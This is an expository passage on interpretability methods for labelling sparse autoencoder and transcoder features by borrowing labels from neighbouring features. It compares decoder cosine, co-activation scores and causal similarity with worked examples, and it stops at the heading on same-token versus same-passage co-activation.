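# Decoder geometry, co-activation or causal connectivity: which similarity defines a feature's neighbours?

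## What does it mean to label a feature by its neighbours?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each of its layers, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Much of their recent work involves splitting activation vectors into simpler parts, called features, and giving each one a short description in plain English. There are far more features than people to describe them, so one shortcut is to give an undescribed feature the description of a similar one. Whether this works depends on how we define similarity between features.

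### From neurons to features

Neurons, the individual units inside a layer, are hard to describe because a single neuron often fires on several unrelated kinds of text, even though they are the obvious parts of a model to describe. Researchers call this polysemanticity and usually explain it by superposition. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) presents superposition as the hypothesis that a model may have more concepts to represent than neurons, so concepts have to share them. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), reports the results of an early attempt to describe neurons anyway. OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write a description for each of 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and then measured how well a second model could predict a neuron's activity from its description. Only 1,000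 descriptions scored 0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

So the unit of study shifted. A feature is one entry of a learned dictionary: a direction in the model's activations, together with a rule for when it is active. (Some papers say "latent" instead.) The most common tool for learning such a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few features chosen from a large stock. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, give a formula for each of its two halves. The first half is the encoder:

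$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

It multiplies $x$ by a matrix of weights, adds an offset, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. What comes out, $z$, is the sparse code, with one number per feature and nearly all of them zero. The second half is the decoder, which turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original vector:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + zW_{\text{dec}}.$$

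If $d_i$ stands for row $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the decoder amounts to

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i .$$

Suppose only features 12 and 80 are active, with strengths 3 and 0.5. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is then $3d_{12} + 0.5d_{80}$ plus the offset. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while penalising codes with many active features. This objective doesn't refer to meaning, so training identifies each feature only by its number.

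Each feature has two vectors. The encoder direction (a column of $W_{\text{enc}}$) is used to detect whether the feature is active, and the decoder direction $d_i$ is what the feature adds to the activations when it is. In Liu and Deng's terms, the encoder reads and the decoder writes. They treat a feature as the pair, and note that earlier work usually identified it with the decoder direction alone. Using only the decoder direction is convenient for measuring angles, but it ignores how the feature is detected.

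A transcoder has the same two halves and a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train one to take the input of an MLP (the block of neurons within a layer) and predict that block's output, so the training error is $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2$ where an SAE would have $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. The point of the change is to link features to one another. With SAEs, an experiment on one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames sets off some later feature, and leave open whether English surnames would do the same. With transcoders, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $j$ in a later layer, on the same token, is

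$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j),$$

where $e_j$ is the later feature's encoder direction. The bracket depends only on trained weights, so it holds for every input; only $z_i$ changes from text to text. There is also a cross-layer variety, which, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes it, learns to predict contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs at once.

Neither kind of dictionary is a neutral list of what the model contains. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced public SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports that transcoders harm the model's predictions more than SAEs on MLP outputs do at equal sparsity. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found across 13 public transcoders that a substantial share of the features active in late layers closely match single neurons. The remaining features varied more between training runs. A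 feature's neighbours are specific to one dictionary, and a second training run could well produce different ones.

### How a feature normally gets its label

The standard way to label a feature is to collect texts on which it fires and ask a language model what they have in common. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran their target models over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded when each feature fired. They then gave 40 excerpts per feature, each 32 tokens long with the activating tokens marked, to another model, Llama 3.1 70b, and asked for a short description. To score the description, they gave it to a model that had to pick out the excerpts on which the feature fires ("detection") or judge whether the right tokens were marked ("fuzzing").

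Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing labels this way costs $200 per million features. Checking the labels with Llama 70b costs roughly thirty times as much per feature, at $588 per 100,000 features for detection and $676 for fuzzing. The older test, in which the same model simulates the feature's activity token by token, costs $18,700 per 100,000. A test based on text embeddings costs only about $50 per 100,000, but its scores track human ratings much less closely (a rank correlation of 0.32, against 0.69 for fuzzing). These figures weaken the cost argument for borrowing labels, because a borrowed label needs checking as much as a new one does.

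The better argument is that fresh labels are often bad or unavailable. In one Gemma dictionary of 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that on average 15% of a layer's features never fired in their sample, so a labelling model would have no excerpts to work from. Using longer passages cut this to 5%. Label quality also depends on which excerpts the model sees. Showing it only the strongest activations tends to produce a clear but overly narrow label, while excerpts from the whole range of strengths can produce a label so broad that it hardly distinguishes the feature from others.

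Some labels are wrong. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that fires on phrases such as "rather than", but that Neuronpedia, a public database, labelled "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". They had trained a model to write labels and scored it against Neuronpedia's. They reviewed 100 cases in which the model had scored zero and traced more than 40 to a poor Neuronpedia label.

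Other labels fit the texts they came from but fail elsewhere. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, took features of Gemma-3-27B that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content. Depending on the layer, these features failed to fire in 7% to 15% of cases on English paraphrases of the same sentences, and in 21% to 30% of cases on Serbian versions. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" did not fire on a sentence about a Polish skier when it was written in Serbian Cyrillic. Copying such a label to a neighbouring feature carries over its inaccuracies.

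### Borrowing a label

Biologists have long had a similar problem, because sequencing yields many genes whose function nobody has tested. A standard way to guess the function is "guilt by association", which assumes that a gene probably shares the function of well-studied genes that resemble it. The resemblance may be a similar DNA sequence or activity under the same conditions, called co-expression. The review *Plant genome and transcriptome annotations* gives ribosomes as a case where co-expression works well, since a cell needs all the parts of a ribosome together. Biologists disagree about how widely the principle holds. Wolfe, Kohane and Butte (2005) support it in *Systematic survey reveals general applicability of "guilt-by-association" within gene coexpression networks*, while Gillis and Pavlidis (2012), in *“Guilt by Association” Is the Exception Rather Than the Rule*, found the functional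 information concentrated in a very few interactions.

The simplest version in biology is a vote. In *Ligand Similarity Complements Sequence, Physical Interaction, and Co-Expression for Gene Function Prediction*, a gene's score for a function is the fraction of its neighbours that already carry that function as an annotation. Label transfer between features can follow the same pattern:

1. Choose a measure of similarity $s(f,g)$ between two features.
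2. For an unlabelled feature $f$, find the $k$ most similar features that have labels. Call this set $N_k(f)$.
3. Let each of them vote for its own label, with a weight equal to its similarity to $f$.
4. Give $f$ the winning label if its support is strong enough, and otherwise leave $f$ unlabelled.

If the similarities are positive, the support for a label $\ell$ is its share of the total weight:

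$$\text{support}(\ell) = \frac{\sum_{g \in N_k(f),\ \text{label}(g)=\ell} s(f,g)}{\sum_{g \in N_k(f)} s(f,g)} .$$

Suppose three of a feature's five neighbours are labelled "legal clauses", with similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and the other two are labelled "financial terms", with similarities of 0.6 and 0.4. "Legal clauses" then accounts for 2.0 of the total similarity of 3.0, or two thirds. The feature would get that label with a threshold of 0.6 but not with one of 0.75.

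Because support is a share, five very distant neighbours that happen to agree will score a perfect 1, so a sensible rule for abstaining also needs a minimum similarity. Free-text labels also rarely match word for word. For the feature that missed the Polish skier, a second labelling model wrote "Olympic athletes and comebacks", which a literal count would treat as a different label from "Olympic athletes". Someone has to group the labels before the vote. Even then, the majority can mislead. *Topology of molecular interaction networks* notes that the property most of a protein's neighbours share is not necessarily the best annotation.

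Li and colleagues used the simplest version of this procedure as a baseline for their trained model. For each held-out feature, they found the labelled feature with the largest inner product and copied its label, with no vote and no option to abstain. A language model then graded the copied label against the feature's own Neuronpedia label. On Llama-3.1-8B, copied labels averaged 58.5 out of 100, against 76.2 for the trained model's labels. On Gemma-2-9B, copied labels averaged only 32 to 33. Because the Neuronpedia labels are themselves unreliable, these scores measure agreement with automatic labels more than correctness. The scores also depend on having enough labelled features. With 1,024 per layer, under 1% of the full set, copying reached only a little over half of its final score on Llama.

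An inner product is one choice of similarity among several, and three families matter most.

- Decoder geometry compares the directions of two features' decoder vectors, usually by the cosine of the angle between them (the decoder cosine), on the assumption that features which write similar things into the activations have similar functions.
- Co-activation measures how often two features are active on the same token or in the same stretch of text, on the assumption that features which occur on the same occasions belong to the same subject or process.
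- Causal connectivity compares two features' causal profiles, meaning the lists of their measured causes and effects inside the model, on the assumption that features with the same causes and effects play the same role.

Decoder cosine requires only the trained dictionary, so it can be computed even for a feature that never fired in any sample. Co-activation requires a large body of text, and measured effects require running the model and usually intervening in it.

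### What a label can describe

In biology, each kind of similarity tends to reveal one aspect of function. *Elucidating gene function and function evolution through comparison of co-expression networks* gives the example of a gene whose sequence resembles those of known protein kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. The resemblance suggests what the gene's product does chemically, but not which proteins it acts on or in which process. The word "function" therefore covers several questions about a gene, just as "label" does about a feature.

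A trigger label describes what activates the feature. An effect label describes what the feature does to the model's output, such as which words it makes more likely. A topic label names the feature's subject area. For example, a feature might fire on the opening bracket of a function call in code. Its trigger label would be "opening brackets after function names", its effect label might be "makes argument names more likely", and its topic label would be "programming". All three could be correct, and a neighbour might share any one of them without the others.

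Automatic labelling mostly produces trigger labels, because the labelling model reads the text on which a feature fires. Liu and Deng object that even an accurate trigger label cannot specify what would change if the feature were switched off. For some features, the effect is also much easier to describe than the trigger. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description fits the text that activates it. Among the features they tested, those with poor trigger labels had a slight tendency to have effects that were easier to describe.

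How a feature can be labelled also depends on its depth in the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and Deng could match many early-layer features to the input tokens they respond to, and many late-layer features to the output tokens they promote. When they tested the output matches, deleting a feature that their method had tied to a group of related tokens changed the model's score for the top token more than deleting a comparison feature did, in 88% to 100% of pairs. But in the two Gemma-2 models they studied, only about a quarter of features passed their test for a coherent group of output tokens (the exact share depends on cutoffs they set by inspection), so a list of words will not work as an effect label for every feature.

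Topic labels are the coarsest kind. Hussein and colleagues mapped 16,384 Gemma features, grouped them into clusters and had a language model name each cluster. A reader can learn from the cluster's name roughly where a feature belongs, but little about when it fires.

This makes it hard to borrow labels from neighbours, because most available labels describe what triggers a feature, while decoder cosine, the similarity that takes the least compute, compares what features write. A high decoder cosine is primarily evidence that two features have similar effects. It is evidence of similar triggers only if features with similar effects also fire on similar inputs.

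Feature splitting and feature absorption in learned dictionaries further complicate labelling a feature by its neighbours. In feature splitting, one feature of a small dictionary appears as several narrower features in a larger one. A single "fruit" feature, for example, might become separate features for apples, citrus and berries. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire where a more specific feature fires instead. A "dog" feature might fire on spaniels and terriers but not on poodles, because a separate poodle feature already contributes the "dog" part of the meaning.

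After splitting, the nearest labelled feature may well be a sibling. The topic "fruit" still fits when copied from the apple feature to the citrus feature, but the trigger "apples" does not. Absorption creates exceptions to the general feature's own trigger label, so "dogs" is wrong about poodles even before anyone copies it. Something related may explain the Serbian failures. Karne suggests, but did not test, that when a specific feature does not fire, a more general relative may be firing in its place.

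## What does a small angle between decoder directions say about two features?

For two features with decoder directions $d_i$ and $d_j$, the decoder cosine is

$$\cos(d_i,d_j)=\frac{d_i\cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}.$$

The cosine between two decoder directions is 1 when both features write in the same direction, 0 when the directions are perpendicular, and −1 when they are opposite. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, and standard SAE training fixes every decoder vector at length 1 anyway (Paulo and Belrose, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*). Multiplying the decoder matrix by its transpose therefore gives the cosine for every pair of features in the dictionary.

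Comparing decoder directions requires no text, which is convenient but slightly risky because some of the features may be dead. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of the features, respectively, never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Each of these dead features still has a nearest neighbour, but training may have done little to shape its decoder vector. Anyone who wants a clean neighbour list has to run the model on text first to find the dead features and remove them.

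### How large does a cosine have to be?

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that one direction lies along the first axis, the cosine between them is the first coordinate of the other direction's unit vector. The squares of that vector's coordinates add up to 1, so in $d$ dimensions each square averages $1/d$, and positive and negative values are equally likely. Chance cosines therefore have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Activation vectors in Mistral-7B have 4,096 dimensions, which gives a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. For GPT-2 Small, with 768 dimensions, it is 0.036.

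A nearest neighbour is the best of many candidates, so its chance level is higher. Among 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the one closest to a given feature typically has a cosine of about 0.06, four standard deviations above zero. That is still tiny next to the values that researchers treat as a match:

| Decoder cosine | Angle | Standard deviations above zero (4,096 dimensions) | Length of the part that points elsewhere |
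|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 73° | 19 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 32 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 46° | 45 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 58 | 0.44 |

The last column gives the length of what remains of one unit-length direction after subtracting its projection onto the other. A cosine of 0.7 is extremely unlikely by chance, but the remainder is still about as long as the projection.

Decoder directions in trained dictionaries overlap more than random directions would, partly for a mathematical reason. When a dictionary has many more features than dimensions, the average squared cosine between its directions cannot fall much below $1/d$ (the Welch bound). Random directions are already near this minimum, so almost any structure raises the average. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) found that squared overlap between decoder directions grew during training across the SAE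 designs they tried, using dictionaries of 16,384 features for the small model Pythia-160M.

Activations on related texts also occupy only a small part of the space. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran prompts containing time words through GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. They found that 14 perpendicular directions accounted for 90% of the variation in the activations, compared with 33 for place names. Features in such a small region have much less room to be perpendicular. In 14 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.27, so a cosine of 0.3 between two features for time words may mean only that both concern time. A single cutoff for a whole dictionary is therefore hard to defend, and it is fairer to compare a candidate neighbour with other features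 on the same subject.

### What later layers do with the difference

Borrowing a label on the strength of a decoder cosine rests on an assumption about the rest of the model, namely that later layers respond similarly to similar directions. Suppose a later unit responds to activations through a weight vector $e$. Its response to one unit of feature $i$ is $e\cdot d_i$. For decoder vectors of length 1, the difference between its responses to two features has a limit:

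$$|e\cdot d_i-e\cdot d_j|\;\le\;\lVert e\rVert\,\sqrt{2-2\cos(d_i,d_j)}.$$

At a cosine of 0.9, the square root is 0.45, which is not small. The difference can be much larger if $e$ is long and lies along $d_i-d_j$.

For example, in two dimensions, suppose $d_1=(1,\,0)$ and $d_2=(0.9,\,0.44)$, which have a cosine of 0.9, and the next layer multiplies the second coordinate by ten. The vectors become $(1,\,0)$ and $(0.9,\,4.4)$, and their cosine drops to 0.20. The same layer would turn the perpendicular pair $(0.71,\,0.71)$ and $(-0.71,\,0.71)$ into a pair with a cosine of 0.98. So a later layer can pull similar decoder directions apart and bring distant ones together. How often this happens depends on how unevenly the layer's weights stretch the space, and the decoder matrix contains no information about that.

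### Which inner product?

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) formally states the general point behind the stretched example. Rotating the activation space or scaling it uniformly preserves every cosine, but an arbitrary invertible linear map $A$ in general does not. Under such a map, a vector $d$ that a feature adds to the activations becomes $Ad$, while a vector $e$ used to detect something in them becomes $A^{-\top}e$. Their dot product is unchanged, because $(A^{-\top}e)\cdot(Ad)=e\cdot d$. The contribution of one transcoder feature to another, $z_i(d_i\cdot e_j)$, is therefore the same in any coordinates, unlike the cosine between two decoder directions.

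Whether this undermines a neighbour list depends on where in the model the dictionary sits. The attention part of a layer compares query and key vectors by their dot product. Transforming all the queries by any invertible matrix, and the keys by its inverse transpose, leaves the model's output unchanged (some position-encoding schemes reduce this freedom without removing it). The angle between two query vectors therefore depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights is stored. Yao and colleagues point out that this freedom does not affect the residual stream, the running sum that carries activations from layer to layer. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs there, so the objection from attention does not apply to their angles. SAE training also depends on the geometry of the activations, because reconstruction error is a squared distance. In general, only rotations, reflections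 and shifts preserve that distance, so retraining on stretched activations could well produce different features.

Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a different measure of angle, the causal inner product. They wanted concepts that can vary freely of one another, such as a word's language and the gender it expresses, to come out as perpendicular. Their construction starts from the model's output step. The model gives each possible next token $y$ the score $\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)$, where $\lambda(x)$ is the final activation vector for the text $x$ and $\gamma(y)$ is a vector belonging to the token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the change of coordinates:

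$$g(y)=A\,(\gamma(y)-\bar\gamma_0),\qquad \ell(x)=A^{-\top}\lambda(x).$$

Here $\bar\gamma_0$ is a constant vector. The output probabilities stay the same, and ordinary dot products now work for both kinds of vector. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes the benefit as a single geometry for probing (detecting a concept) and steering (adding one).

In practice Park, Choe and Veitch take $A$ to be $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. For two directions that features add to the final activation vector, the new inner product then works out as

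$$\langle d_i,d_j\rangle = d_i^{\top}\,\Sigma\,d_j .$$

Dividing by the lengths under the same inner product gives the causal cosine, which is the correlation, across the whole vocabulary, between the score changes that the two features cause directly. If one feature raises "Monday" and "Tuesday" and lowers "apple", and the other does nearly the same, the causal cosine is high even where the ordinary cosine is moderate. This makes it a much better basis than the ordinary cosine for giving two features the same effect label. But it covers only their direct effect on the output. A feature in the middle of the network also acts through all the later layers, and the token vectors carry no information about what those layers do.

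### The encoder can point elsewhere

The encoder detects features, so none of these choices of angle affects detection. In a "tied" SAE, however, each feature's encoder and decoder directions are the same. If two features have a decoder cosine of 0.8, each unit of one raises the other's detection score by 0.8, whether or not the other feature's concept is present. Most current SAEs are untied, so training can remove this cross-talk by moving the encoder directions.

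Two features with similar decoder directions can have nearly opposite encoder directions. For example, let the decoder directions be $d_1=(1,\,0)$ and $d_2=(0.8,\,0.6)$. The encoder directions that have a dot product of 1 with their own feature's decoder direction and 0 with the other's are $e_1=(1,\,-1.33)$ and $e_2=(0,\,1.67)$. The decoder cosine is 0.8, and the encoder cosine is −0.8.

Trained SAEs show this effect in a less extreme form. Costa and Tolooshams compared tied and untied versions of four SAE designs. In the untied versions, pairs that were often strongly active together tended to have positive decoder cosines, while one feature's encoder had a response close to zero to the other's decoder direction. In the most constrained tied version, equally co-active pairs mostly had decoder cosines near zero. Two concepts could therefore be neighbours in one dictionary and perpendicular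 in another because the SAEs were designed differently. A cosine cutoff chosen for one design needs to be checked before it is used with another.

### Why splitting produces families of close directions

Feature splitting is the most familiar source of high cosines. Suppose activations on text about San Francisco contain a shared part $s$, and that text about a particular landmark adds a part $u_i$ of its own, with all these parts perpendicular and of length 1. A large dictionary can give each landmark a single feature that writes both parts at once, in the direction $a\,s+b\,u_i$. Any two of these features then have the cosine

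$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+b^2}.$$

Suppose two features' decoder directions each combine a shared part with a unique part, and all these parts are orthogonal. The cosine between the directions is 0.5 if the shared and unique parts are equally strong, and 0.8 if the shared part is twice as strong. High cosines within a family of features therefore show that much of what each feature writes is common to the family.

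Training favours the combined features because many SAEs have a sparsity penalty proportional to the sum of the active features' strengths (the L1 penalty). Writing $2s+u_i$ with separate features for the city and the landmark gives a penalty of 3, while a single combined feature gives $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. Dalili and Mahdavi prove more generally that adding an in-between direction lowers the expected loss even when a set of perpendicular directions already reconstructs a concept completely. Their proof assumes an L1 penalty and the best possible code for every input, so it does not cover SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

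The best-known maps of such families come from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which uses decoder cosine to map the surroundings of several features across all three of its dictionaries. One "San Francisco" feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary becomes two features in the 4-million one and eleven in the 34-million one. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio lie close to a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and Solano County are farther away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are farther still. A plain-language summary by Anthropic also lists the Golden State Warriors, the 1906 earthquake, Governor Gavin Newsom and the film *Vertigo* among the bridge's neighbours.

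A broad label such as "San Francisco" would fit most of the closest neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but "the Golden Gate Bridge" would fit none of them. Sometimes neighbours don't even share a topic. An immunology feature has groups of neighbours for immune disorders, particular diseases, antibodies and vaccines, but also a separate group for legal and social immunity, which has little in common with the others except the word. A feature for inner conflict has neighbours for guilt and reluctance, but also for balancing trade-offs and for opposing legal principles.

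These maps are good evidence that cosine similarity tracks relatedness in some neighbourhoods, but weaker evidence that it does so in general, because Templeton and colleagues chose central features they found interesting and judged the neighbours by eye, without counting the unrelated ones. Overlap between directions may also make features respond a little less specifically. The bridge feature fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and Templeton and colleagues list interference between non-perpendicular features as one possible cause.

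### Continuous concepts

Unlike landmarks, temperatures, ages and colours shade into one another. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied such concepts in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and found that their activations spread along curves and curved surfaces, called manifolds. When they moved activations step by step from the centre of the activations for "Wednesday" tokens to the centre of those for "Thursday" tokens, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the shape has some effect on the model's output.

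An SAE may "capture" a manifold with a small fixed group of directions that are all available at every point, or "tile" it with features that each cover one stretch. If the months are points on a circle and each has its own tile, adjacent decoder directions are 30° apart and have a cosine of 0.87. January's nearest neighbours are December and February, while July has a cosine of −1 with January. With 36 tiles, adjacent directions have a cosine of 0.98. An SAE could instead capture the same circle with two perpendicular axes and their opposites, and no two of these four directions would have a positive cosine. Real month features probably also share a common "month" part, which would raise all these values.

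How many tiles a manifold needs depends on how many features may fire for it at once. Dalili and Mahdavi show that, for a concept filling $m$ dimensions with at most $k<m$ features active, the number $N$ of directions satisfies

$$N\;\ge\;C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(m-k)/k},$$

where $t$ is the length of the activation, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error and $C$ is a constant. For a three-dimensional concept with one active feature, halving the error quadruples this minimum. Once $k$ reaches $m$, however, $m$ directions are enough. Tight sparsity therefore encourages tiling.

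Modell and colleagues, whom Dalili and Mahdavi cite, conjectured that sparsity penalties lead dictionaries to cover manifolds with nearly parallel vectors. Measured families look less closely aligned than that. Dalili and Mahdavi linked decoder directions in a Mistral-7B dictionary whenever their cosine was at least 0.5, and counted how many dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation in each linked cluster of more than three features. In the median cluster, the number of features was 1.67 times the number of dimensions. At that ratio, ten features would need six dimensions, far more than they would need if they were nearly parallel. Linking can also place dissimilar features in the same cluster, because two features that each have a cosine of 0.5 with a third can have a cosine of −0.5 with each other.

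When features tile a concept densely, a nearest-neighbour list fills up with pieces of that one concept. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 features of the Mistral dictionary for their response to month names, and the 12 that contributed most supplied only 28% of the group's activation on those words. Ten such neighbours could all vote for the label "months", but their votes would be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. A narrower label such as "February" would be wrong for the next feature. Features can also divide a concept in less obvious ways. In the dictionaries of Bhalla and colleagues, some year features responded to the final digit, firing on one year in every ten, while others responded to the decade. Both kinds fire on 1987, but the trigger label for one kind would be wrong for the other.

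Tiling can also leave related features off the list entirely. Bhalla and colleagues took the three most relevant features for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and tested whether various measures would group the nine by concept. Decoder cosine failed, while two measures based on which features fire together separated the groups most clearly. Nine features are very few, but the result fits their argument that features that tile different stretches of a manifold need not point in similar directions.

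Dalili and Mahdavi address this by treating the family as the unit. Their SAE gives each feature a small block of directions, and a single block in Mistral-7B kept the months in their circular order. One topic label can then cover the block. On GPT-2, though, automatic labels were less accurate at predicting when a block would fire (83.2%) than when a single feature in an ordinary SAE would (86.3% to 88.4%), probably because a block covers several related meanings.

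### Do a feature's neighbours survive retraining?

Paulo and Belrose tested how much an SAE's dictionary depends on the random seed that sets its starting weights. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the features of the two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize the average cosine, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

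The proportion of shared features was lower in larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of active features. Earlier studies of small L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared.

This experiment matched individual features and did not compare neighbour lists, but it limits how stable the lists can be, because a pair of neighbours can reappear only if both features do. If features reappeared independently, about 18% of pairs would reappear on Pythia (0.42 squared) and 9% on Llama. They probably don't reappear independently, so the true figures could be higher, up to the single-feature rates of 42% and 30%. Even if both features reappear, they may no longer be neighbours, because a feature counts as reappearing at a cosine of 0.7, which allows it to turn by 46°. In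 the worst case, two features 20° apart in one run could be more than 110° apart in the next.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds explain part of the instability, because many different tilings describe the same curve equally well. For a simple circle, rotation of the tiling alone can't explain it. If four or more evenly spaced features tile the circle, every feature has a counterpart within 45° in a second run, however far the tiling rotates, and that is close enough to pass the 0.7 threshold. Larger changes could prevent a match, such as a switch from tiles to axes, or from decades to final digits.

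Some features without a counterpart in another run are still meaningful. Paulo and Belrose found one in only a single run that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. On average, though, features that recurred in more runs had more accurate labels, so recurrence is a reasonable test of which labels to reuse for matching features. The test only works if the runs used different seeds. Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that they had started all its SAEs from the same seed, so close matches between directions in two of its dictionaries may partly reflect the shared seed.

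## What does firing together say about two features?

Decoder directions show what two features write, but nothing about when they fire. To learn that, someone has to run the model on text and record which features are active on each token. For any two features, the record comes down to four counts. Suppose one feature fires on "Tuesday" and another on any day of the week, and a sample of 10,000 tokens gives these counts:

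| | Weekday feature active | Weekday feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tuesday feature active** | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| **Tuesday feature inactive** | 180 | 9,800 | 9,980 |
| **Total** | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Anyone who borrows labels based on such counts assumes that features that fire together serve the same purpose. How much two features fire together depends on how we combine the four counts into one number.

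### Five ways to score a pair

Write $m_{11}$ for the number of tokens on which both features fire, $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ for those on which only one does, and $m_{00}$ for those on which neither does. Let $n_i$ and $n_j$ be the two features' own totals and $N$ the number of tokens. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, tried five measures when they used co-firing to sort a dictionary into large "lobes":

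$$\text{Jaccard}=\frac{m_{11}}{m_{11}+m_{10}+m_{01}},\qquad \text{Dice}=\frac{2m_{11}}{n_i+n_j},\qquad \text{overlap}=\frac{m_{11}}{\min(n_i,n_j)},$$

$$\text{simple matching}=\frac{m_{11}+m_{00}}{N},\qquad \phi=\frac{m_{11}m_{00}-m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{n_i(N-n_i)\,n_j(N-n_j)}}.$$

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, so it is 0 when the features fire independently of each other. Here are all five for the Tuesday pair and four other invented pairs, again in 10,000 tokens:

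| Pair | Tokens each fires on | Together | Jaccard | Dice | Overlap | Simple matching | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rare features, often together | 20 and 20 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| Two common features, unrelated | 5,000 and 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Tuesday and weekdays | 20 and 200 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| One rare and one common, unrelated | 20 and 5,000 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
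| Two rare features, never together | 20 and 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.996 | −0.002 |

Jaccard, Dice and overlap can't distinguish the two rare features that often fire together from the two common features that fire together only by chance. Simple matching is close to useless for sparse features. It gives 0.996 to a pair that never fires together, because both features are inactive on nearly every token. Jaccard and Dice always rank pairs in the same order, as *Distributional Measures as Proxies for Semantic Relatedness* (2012) shows for words, so choosing between them only matters if there is a cutoff.

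Phi looks like the best of the five here, but it can't exceed 0.31 for features that fire on 20 and 200 tokens. So a pair in which the narrow feature always fires with the broad one scores lower than a pair of equally rare features that fire together half the time. Overlap gives the first pair a perfect score, but it doesn't show which feature is broader. That matters for labels, because "days of the week" is vague but true for the Tuesday feature, while "Tuesday" is wrong for the weekday feature. The original counts show which is broader, since the weekday feature is active on all of the Tuesday feature's tokens, but the Tuesday feature is active on only 10% of the weekday feature's tokens.

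Rarity also affects what counts as a low score. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared two dictionaries for the small model Pythia-70M and counted a feature in one as new if its best Jaccard score with any feature in the other was below 0.1. This made 85% of features new in one setting and 60% in another, compared with 97% and 100% for random firing patterns of matching rarity. A score of 0.1 is about a hundred times the chance level for two unrelated features that each fire on 0.2% of tokens (about 0.001), but well below chance for two that each fire on half of all tokens.

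Scores for rare features are also noisy. A feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens fires about 20 times in a sample of two million, so two chance co-activations can raise its overlap with another feature by 0.1.

### Same token or same passage?

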